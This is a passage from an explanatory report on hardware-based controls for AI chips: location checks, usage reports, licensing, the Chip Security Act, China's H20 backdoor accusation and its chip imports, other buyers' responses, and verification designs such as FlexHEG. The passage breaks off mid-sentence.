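The arrangement O'Gara and colleagues describe also uses an encrypted connection between chip and server, so the data centre's operator could not read what its own chips were sending abroad. Arms-control engineers had tried to avoid this problem by signing readings but leaving them readable. The timing measurement does not depend on encryption, since a signature is enough to identify the chip.

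Some data centres have no connection to outside networks, for security reasons. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is an awkward one because the most sensitive sites are the most likely to be disconnected.

### Reports on what the chips do

A chip's location does not show how it is being used. A chip that is where it should be could be running a hospital's records or helping to design weapons. Usage reports from the hardware would confirm how much computing it had done, what data or training methods its owner had used, or whether the owner had deployed a model.

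The simplest kind of report is a count of the operations a chip has performed. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 290 days, and 100,000 chips in about 29 days.

A total cannot show whether those chips trained one large model or did thousands of unrelated jobs. A regulator would also want to know which chips were working together, and O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways of controlling this. A "fixed set" is a sealed group of chips that can exchange data quickly only with one another. An "adjustable cap" limits how many partners each chip can have, and a regulator can change the limit later. If a buyer state's chips had such a cap, someone abroad could lower it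 and make the state's data centre useless for large training runs without switching off any chips.

Encryption could enforce these limits. The H100 can already encrypt the traffic between itself and the host computer, and later chips may do the same for traffic between chips. That would protect a valuable model from thieves, but if someone other than the owner controlled the keys, they could also limit how many chips the owner linked.

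Owners could try to get around the limits by tampering with a few chips and using them as bridges between groups, or by splitting the training across groups that communicate only occasionally. O'Gara and colleagues expect the second method to become more practical as training over slow connections improves. Regulators might then ask for information about more sites and owners, and each one would add to the privacy problem.

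### A chip that needs permission

With offline licensing, the chip receives licences instead of sending data. Each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation, which a meter inside the chip counts down.

The meter could count energy, multiplications or the data moved to memory, most of which modern GPUs already track in some form. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, favours clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. They are fairly easy to count, hard to tamper with, and give a reasonable estimate of how much training the chip could have done. A licence for 30 days of continuous work at 1.5 billion cycles a second would cover about 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles.

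The chip need not contact anyone during those 30 days, but the issuer would still learn something from the orders. An operator who needs 10,000 full licences every month is evidently running about 10,000 chips around the clock. The length of the licence determines how long the operator can keep running its chips after the issuer refuses a new one. An issuer that wants to be able to stop an operator quickly will prefer short licences, while a buyer state will want long ones or a large reserve.

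Parts of a licensing system for chips already exist. Many computers check the signature on their firmware before they start, and Intel sells licences that unlock certain functions of a processor through a service called Intel On Demand. Chipmakers might have their own reasons to go further. Some of Nvidia's customers have breached its terms by connecting large numbers of its cheaper gaming chips to train AI, which a licence could prevent. O'Gara and colleagues nevertheless say research on licensing for AI hardware is at an early stage.

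### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, was an early advocate in Congress. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he wanted the Commerce Department to write rules requiring location tracking for exported chips and preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster argued that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Google was already tracking the chips in its data centres for security, according to two people who knew about its operations. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them.

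Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and several colleagues from both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The bills called for tracking chips but did not require a way to disable them. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan asked the government to explore location verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the bill's main clauses. They define a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or something physical. The options include periodic audits at the buyer's site, location pings and attestations, here meaning a company's own declarations rather than statements signed by a chip. The Commerce Department would choose, and a single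 mechanism would be enough.

A law that its supporters describe as chip tracking might therefore produce no reports from chips. Foreign governments would not necessarily prefer audits, since someone would have to enter the data centre and count the hardware. Rehman thinks audits would catch smugglers only if the visits were random or at very short notice, because an owner who expected the auditors could move incriminating items beforehand.

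The revision also gave Commerce more time:

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | It must | It may, up to two years after the assessment |

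If the March text became law in December 2026, the basic mechanism would be due by December 2027, while stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. A state that bought chips in 2028 would not know what Commerce would require of the next generation. The requirements would also apply to resales within a foreign country, including those in which no American company took part.

The reporting rule deserves more attention from foreign buyers than the deadlines. It would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, or whenever there was evidence that someone had tried to disable or spoof the mechanism. An owner who blocked the pings out of distrust of the firmware could look much like a smuggler. Another clause would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every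 exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record-keeping to be compulsory, partly because the records could help to verify a future treaty.

### Whether the chipmakers could do it

The semiconductor industry opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first. Some critics pointed out that a major change to a chip's architecture takes two to three years.

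Petrie replied that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the company's processors already contained the key needed for location checks. IAPS thought a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, and its researchers estimated that the firmware update would cost perhaps less than $1 million. Petrie's employer donates to the organisation that publishes Transformer, which reported these arguments. Even so, the demonstration on H100s is good evidence that the method does not require a new chip.

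In March 2026 the association went further and called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster contradicted this in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

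Foster co-sponsors the bill and wants it to look practical, so his recollection alone would not settle the matter, but it does fit the technical evidence. The association may also have been partly right, because even if the method is feasible, nobody has shown how it would perform against a smuggler with a laboratory and several months to extract a key.

The industry's worry about losing sales is easier to accept. If foreign governments saw American chips as surveillance devices, some might turn to suppliers such as Huawei, though Transformer judged Chinese chips to be far behind in quality and scale.

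### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, its optional monitoring service, in December 2025. The company confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

In its present form, the software would not stop many smugglers. They could decline to install it, it is read-only and so could not disable a stolen chip, and BIS does not receive the data.

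Turning the service into a government monitoring tool would take fairly little engineering. The chip already signs evidence about itself for Fleet Intelligence, so the main technical step left would be to combine a signed reply with a trustworthy measurement of how long the reply took. Washington would also have to make the service compulsory and give officials access to the results.

### A rule about customers

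A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not need to smuggle them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It came days after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). China denies the spying allegations.

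The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's parent company is headquartered in one of these countries.

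"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a single network count together. The rule also covers chips already abroad if someone transfers them for such a use. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

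A location check would not help enforce this rule, because a chip in Johor that works for a company in Beijing is still at the location listed in its export papers. The rule depends instead on licences and on what companies know about their customers. If officials find that hard to police, they will have a stronger reason to ask for usage reports, which would reveal far more about a buyer state's affairs than a location check would.

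The rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. O'Gara and colleagues had already argued that if Washington worried about smuggling through third countries, reliable location checks could let it allow sales there to continue instead of extending its controls. That gives Malaysia or Brazil a reason to accept chips that report their location. But the same proposal includes deactivating chips that turn up in forbidden countries, so a government that accepted the location check might have to accept a kill switch as well.

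### The 2027 defence bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include it along with two other chip measures. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*), and then had to agree on a final text with the Senate.

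Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described this as the last approval that congressional leaders needed. One companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The ban would increase the incentive to smuggle these chips, and therefore the demand for location checks.

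Congress was expected to release the final text within days. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House's drafts but no compromise version. In remarks that his office released on 6 December, Senator Jim Banks was still pressing the Senate to pass the bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). So it was still unclear whether Commerce would keep its choice between audits, declarations and pings, and how long it would have to decide.

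Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill early in 2027. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would bring back the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out.

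## 2025 and 2026: how China and other buyers have responded

The American proposals began to affect foreign buyers before Congress had passed any of them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had reduced the H20's performance so it could sell the chip in China under American export rules. The CAC cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to submit supporting documents.

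### An accusation based on American plans

All the evidence the CAC offered came from the United States. According to TRT World, the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. It did not name the experts, but it may have meant those who had agreed with Congressman Bill Foster two months earlier that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products.

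None of this showed that an H20 could do either thing. The technology could be mature without being in that chip, and lawmakers would have little reason to require tracking by law if they thought the chips already sent tracking data to Washington. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator described the security problems as "exposed". The state news agency Xinhua more cautiously called the risks "alleged" in its English report, which China Daily ran as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, also discussed what would happen "if" the chips had backdoor risks.

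The CAC did not mention Crypto AG, and Chinese officials and state media seem to have cited the affair rarely, if at all, in the dispute over AI chips. They had more recent material. The CAC could read in a published bill what American lawmakers wanted from Nvidia's chips, whereas Crypto AG's customers learned what American officials wanted from their machines only through a leak.

Nvidia denied the accusation, telling the Associated Press in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". David Reber, the company's chief security officer, then argued that nobody should build such functions into chips. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* reports his reasoning that attackers would try to take over a kill switch or tracking function, and that hospitals, airlines and self-driving cars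 depend on Nvidia's chips. Reber did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as "Find my phone". That position allowed for Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced four months later.

This argument is strongest against a universal kill switch, because anyone who stole the means of triggering it could stop every chip at once. It is weaker against a location check that only produces a signed reply. A Chinese buyer who doubted Nvidia's denial still had no way to verify it.

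Independent specialists also doubted the accusation. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported it without judging it in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). A reader of his blog quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement gave so little detail. Another reader pointed out that a GPU sits inside a computer and does not handle networking, so it was unclear how a shutdown command would reach it. An operator can also block outside connections. A chip that needed regular permission to run would avoid this problem, but the reader who suggested it thought users would easily notice.

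The tracking claim was more plausible than the shutdown claim, given the prototype location software for Nvidia's H100. But that software works only if someone installs it and allows it to send replies outside the building, so the prototype is not evidence of a hidden tracker.

### What Chinese buyers did

After the summons, Beijing discouraged companies from using the H20 but did not publicly ban it. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the authorities sent companies notices over several weeks advising against the chip. The advice was strongest for government and national security work. The CAC does not appear to have published any technical findings about the H20.

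Attention then moved to the H200, a much better chip. The Trump administration agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the press reported that Beijing had approved some purchases. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

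In August 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, another internet company, had each just received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was licensing imports case by case. Washington had reportedly approved up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

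By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, thirty times as many as those two companies had received in August. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running finished models.

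The companies themselves wanted Nvidia's products. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer Alibaba had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American export rules. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion.

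A university with links to the Chinese army bought Nvidia H200 chips in October, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). One purchase is weak evidence of what the army thinks of the chips, since a university can keep a server disconnected from outside networks. But the notices of 2025 should have deterred this kind of buyer in particular.

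James judged in August that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips were already cornering the market. The graphics-card orders reported two months later suggest that he exaggerated. The H200 can still do things that Chinese alternatives cannot, especially with Nvidia's software, so the shift to Chinese chips is partly due to official pressure. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, has gained most from the official preference for domestic processors. The shift will probably go furthest in inference.

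### Why Beijing held the chips back

A real fear of backdoors would explain why the warnings were strongest for government work. It might also explain the preference for Chinese chips in inference. A company can resume an interrupted training run later, but its customers would lose service immediately if someone abroad shut down its inference chips.

Other decisions are harder to explain as precautions against spying. Keeping most H200s outside the mainland would do little to protect a Chinese company's secrets, because a rigged chip in Malaysia could leak its data as easily as one in Shanghai. Keeping them out does leave more of the home market to Chinese chipmakers. The government also let companies import H200s without itself announcing that Nvidia had resolved the concerns about the H20, although Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for both chips.

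The timing also suggests bargaining. Chen, in *For Nvidia*, noted that the summons came two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales and days after trade talks in Stockholm. When Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures just before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry objected to the restrictions as "economic coercion" and American overreach but did not raise backdoors.

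Concern about dependence on American technology probably explains more of Beijing's behaviour than suspicion of any circuit. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, and allowed them again in July, without needing a kill switch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told Americans that continued sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. A Chinese official could believe Nvidia's denial about backdoors and still see Huang's argument as a reason to limit imports.

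But dependence is also a security concern, so the two explanations overlap. A government that expects a rival to cut off its supply may reasonably want its own chips even if they are worse. The public accusation of a backdoor gave Beijing a simpler reason to prefer them and put Nvidia on the defensive.

### Singapore wanted access

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called for "trusted access" in November 2026, just after Washington imposed licence requirements on Singapore and four other countries. She wanted legitimate businesses to keep getting advanced chips (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*) and was not objecting to monitoring.

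In 2025, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of its chips were in use there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the others were shipped directly to other countries. He offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using the chips that did enter the country (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). BIS had already done one such check in June 2025, when it examined goods, documents and compliance at Megaspeed, a data-centre company that American officials were investigating.

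Wong's offer went further than a location check in one respect, because the inspectors could ask what the chips were doing. But they would come at Singapore's invitation and look at a particular company. A chip that reports automatically does not let the host government decide each time whether to allow a check. Wong also stressed that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

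Cooperation has not removed all the distrust. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help with its own inquiries into suspected chip diversion, despite repeated requests. Still, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore on 1 December and said Washington wanted it "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). If Singapore helped to write the standard, the buyer state might have a say in who inspects and who keeps the results.

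### Europe, the Gulf and India

European worries about American control have focused more on the American F-35 fighter jet than on AI chips. Rumours spread in 2025 that the jet had a kill switch. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites reporting that it has none but depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that Washington can withhold. The owner of an AI chip without a kill switch could be similarly dependent if the chip needed new firmware or licences from the United States.

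Kellerman sees chip tracking as a large transfer of power to Washington, and doubts that Europe can escape it quickly. The European Union committed €43 billion to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but according to one estimate its share will probably reach only 11.7 per cent. Even with more factories, Europe might still lack an independent supplier, because American companies dominate AI chip design.

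Gulf governments that want very large data centres have accepted conditions they may dislike in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners.

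India has tried to depend less on foreign chip designers by supporting RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor executes. Vipra notes in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that China and the EU also support it as a route to digital sovereignty. Designers who use an open instruction set do not need a licence from Arm or Intel. But buyers cannot use the standard to check what else is on a finished chip, and making the chip still requires a factory.

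Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit hardware and source code to government laboratories before selling there, a rule prompted by fears of Chinese surveillance. If India applied the same standard to AI accelerators, Nvidia would have to open its firmware to Indian inspectors.

### Do reporting rules drive buyers away?

Critics of the Chip Security Act predict that buyers will turn to other suppliers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that governments will come to see American chips as instruments of American regulation. Suppliers elsewhere, particularly in Europe and Israel, could then attract customers by appearing neutral, even if their products were no better. CSIS treats the H20 dispute as an early example and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying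 the F-35.

Neither comparison fits exactly. Beijing had reasons to favour Chinese chips before anyone proposed location checks, and the F-35's rising cost also deterred buyers. The American trade associations that warn of lost sales have a commercial interest in avoiding the rules, but their warning may still be right.

Vipra, an Indian researcher who was then a fellow at a Brazilian law school, is more concerned about foreign buyers than about Nvidia's market share. She argues that hardware controls tend to spread beyond their original purpose, so a system built to catch smugglers could later be used to monitor ordinary commercial work. She also thinks an international agreement requires trust first, and that a country which imposes controls on everyone else is unlikely to build that trust. The targeted countries would have a stronger incentive to build a separate chip industry, which would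 weaken the controls.

Her 2024 article also gives a reason to doubt that buyers could leave American suppliers soon. American export law covers chips made elsewhere with American technology, so, she wrote, Washington could impose hardware controls on those too. A European or Israeli accelerator might then have to include the same reporting functions as Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are the obvious exception, but they would make the buyer dependent on a company under Chinese law.

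Supporters of the bill reply that location checks would allow more exports. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a government that cannot tell where chips go must either restrict sales to whole regions, which encourages those regions to look for other suppliers, or tolerate smuggling. If the government could check locations, it could allow sales to trusted countries with less risk. The Center wants software that locates a chip to within about 50 miles without accessing the owner's models or data. Nvidia and other firms would hold the results and contact officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

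Dorsey (2026) also defends the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. She argues that location checks would make smuggling harder while protecting private information, but does not claim that they would increase exports.

The restrictions of November 2026 support the first half of the Center's argument. Washington had no system for verifying chips' locations and imposed licence requirements on five whole countries. It is much less certain that it would have exempted chips whose locations could be verified. The new rules also cover chips outside China that Chinese customers use remotely, and a location check cannot detect that use.

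The claims about privacy also need some qualification:

- **Accuracy.** Fifty miles is about 80 km, which a signal travelling at the speed of light covers there and back in roughly half a millisecond. The check would need a server very close to each data centre and almost no delay in between. The H100 demonstration, according to Kellerman, located a chip only to within 500 km.
- **Kill switches.** The Center says that the bill forbids them. The clause it quotes provides only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning. That does not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch or another law from demanding one.
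- **Who sees the data.** Keeping the results with companies protects a foreign buyer only if the companies can refuse to hand them over. Kellerman expects that the American government could easily subpoena them.

Many governments that already rely on American protection or badly want the chips would probably accept narrow, disclosed checks. A government that sees the United States as a likely enemy would care more about what American officials could demand later.

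### What each government can demand in secret

No published American or Chinese law orders chipmakers to build in backdoors, but both countries give officials broader powers, and foreign buyers have to judge how far those powers extend. The main American surveillance power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel certain companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. China's closest equivalent is the 2017 National Intelligence Law. China also introduced rules in 2021 on reporting security flaws in hardware and software.

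| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must help the intelligence agencies | Communications and related service providers that receive an order | All organisations and citizens |
| Role of the courts | A special court approves the general procedures, and a provider can contest an order there | None under the National Intelligence Law |
| Secrecy | The provider must protect the secrecy of the collection | Anyone who learns secrets of intelligence work must keep them |
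| Newly found product flaws | No general duty to tell the government | The maker must tell the industry ministry within two days |

The American law, Section 702, is narrower and probably does not cover Nvidia when it only sells a chip. It might cover Nvidia when the company runs a cloud service that receives data from customers' machines, because Congress extended the law in 2024 to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Mandatory location reports could therefore change a chipmaker's legal position as well as its product.

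The Chinese law is broader and vaguer. It requires intelligence work to respect lawful rights, and Huawei has argued that nothing in it obliges the company to plant backdoors. But a foreign customer could not rely on a Chinese court to enforce that reading against the security services. The 2021 rules add a more specific risk, because the ministry receives reports of flaws in Huawei products within two days, often before a repair exists, and an intelligence service with access to those reports could exploit the flaws without needing a backdoor. Until a flaw is repaired, the rules also restrict what anyone may tell foreigners other than the product's maker.

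The American safeguards protect foreigners less than they protect Americans. Section 702 is meant to target foreigners abroad, and judges supervise it largely to protect people in the United States. The Indonesian or Brazilian foreign ministry, for example, could not expect those judges to protect its secrets from American intelligence.

The US government can also use export controls to put pressure on a company without publicity. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, and the law generally keeps licence information confidential. It can also tell a single company by letter that a product needs a licence. It sent Nvidia such a letter about the H20 chip on 9 April 2025, and the public found out six days later because Nvidia had to warn investors that it would lose billions of dollars. A condition that cost Nvidia little, such as keeping a certain record or delaying a firmware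 update, might never become public.

These powers cover only the help that officials can compel. Motorola wrote the NSA's algorithm into Crypto AG's machines after its chief executive agreed to help without a court order. Neither country's law prevents a company from cooperating voluntarily, so a buyer cannot rule out secret help by reading the statutes.

### Reports from chips certified in Beijing

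American officials have already acted on a concern similar to China's about foreign hardware that reports on itself. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule banning the sale of new passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian communications and self-driving technology, starting with software in 2027 models. Officials feared that the cars could send sensitive data abroad or be controlled remotely. They acted because the Chinese or Russian government could exert power over the suppliers, and they did not have to show that any particular car contained a backdoor.

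The CAC made much the same complaint about the H20, with similarly thin technical evidence. Washington would almost certainly refuse to let Huawei's AI chips send reports from American data centres, even if Beijing published the format of every message and certified that the chips sent nothing else. American telecoms regulators stopped approving new Huawei equipment in 2022, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using the company's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules.

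It is harder to say whether Washington would accept reports from Huawei chips in China, for instance under an agreement to limit very large training runs. The danger would be false reports. Huawei writes the firmware and controls the keys that sign it, so a valid signature would not reassure an inspector who suspected Huawei of helping the Chinese government cheat. American secrets would not be at risk, because the machines and their data would be Chinese.

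Even honest reports would cover only the chips that sent them, and American inspectors would also want to know how many others Huawei had made. Vipra raises the same problem with the United States, arguing that if it imposed monitoring on advanced chips, other countries could not verify whether it was also having unmonitored ones made.

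## 2024 to 2026: verification hardware that both sides could accept

American inspectors would distrust reports from Huawei's chips, and Chinese operators would worry about what Nvidia's chips might send to Washington. Since 2024, researchers have been designing hardware that might satisfy both. Most of it monitors the AI chip from outside, so neither side has to trust the chip.

As in arms control, the host runs the monitored site, here a data centre, and the inspector receives the evidence. Either may also be the vendor state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, set out six largely independent layers of verification for projects that occupy thousands of AI chips for months:

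| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | The inspector may distrust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The best positions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, backed by re-running some of the work | Imprecise, and needs computers both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
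| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can collect | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Any one of the six layers could in principle verify an agreement if it were complete, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. However, none of the technical layers is complete.

### Six problems with relying on the chip

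Baker and colleagues list six unsolved problems with the security features of AI chips, two of which concern how companies have worked so far. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading firms' protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use to shield data and check firmware. Chipmakers also seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia's AI chips lacked a separate area for security functions.

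The other four problems would remain even if companies took more care. Security measures can slow a chip down or delay its release, which gives the maker a commercial reason to skimp on them. The inspector may distrust the companies that design and manufacture the chip. The host controls the building, so its engineers can take as long as they like to attack the chip. Finally, nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

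Which problem matters most depends on who made the chip. An American inspector checking Nvidia chips in Malaysia would worry mainly about the host's engineers, while Malaysia would worry about the supplier. The same inspector checking Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre would have both worries.

### A second processor in a sealed case

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a small computer used only to check an AI chip's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this computer the guarantee processor and proposes sealing it with the chip inside a case that detects tampering. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can do its checks without relying on the chip's own reports.

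Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each guarantee processor would count its own AI chip's operations and exchange signed counts with the others. The inspector would receive one signed statement that the total was below the limit, but would not learn the exact total or anything about the model.

Opening the case would trigger a circuit that erases the signing key, so nobody could use the key to forge statements. In some versions the circuit also blows microscopic fuses and ruins the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor to prevent anyone from triggering it remotely.

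Their proposal nevertheless allows for a slower kill switch. The guarantee processor might have to install approved firmware every three months or so, or else block the AI chip. Whoever approved the firmware could stop a data centre by withholding approval. Petrie and colleagues suggest this authority could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If a group of states held it, a buyer state outside the group would be no better off than with American licences.

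A state willing to report but not to accept remote control could ask for a simpler device. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that verification needs only a case that shows signs of tampering. The device must be able to disable the chip only if it is used to guarantee how the chip will be used in the future.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build guarantee processors into new AI chips and wait for older chips to become irrelevant to the most advanced work. It would be faster to replace the network card that an accelerator uses to exchange data with others. Another company might be able to make that card, so the guarantee processor need not come from Nvidia or Huawei. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, and 20 per cent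 if governments strongly backed the scheme.

If the AI chip has no other connection, a backdoor in it can send data out only through the guarantee processor. But a backdoor in the guarantee processor could expose everything. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the enclosed design is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. An alternative spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the AI chip, which would put the chip's maker back in charge of security.

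### Dividing the work between rivals

The guarantee processor's design would be open source, so any government could examine it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) concede that this may not satisfy a suspicious state. They cite long-standing speculation that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two published standards, DES and Dual_EC.

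One remedy is for engineers from both blocs to design the device together and justify every choice to each other, so that an unexplained constant or odd circuit would stand out. If they cannot work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would handle the same data, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could then change the device's output only if the other processor made the same change. This would also block hidden messages in signatures if the signature scheme left neither processor any choice in how to sign.

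Aarne and Petrie think doubling the processors might raise the overhead from about 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. The design also has a political drawback, because either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Two rivals might accept that if each could stop the other's devices, but a smaller country that bought the finished product would depend on both.

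Each bloc could build the sealed enclosures that hold the other's chips, since each would want to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because the builder could use deliberate flaws in them to restrict its rival's chips.

### Recording what leaves the building

Another approach leaves the AI chips alone and monitors their connections. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop the host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, and it operates as follows:

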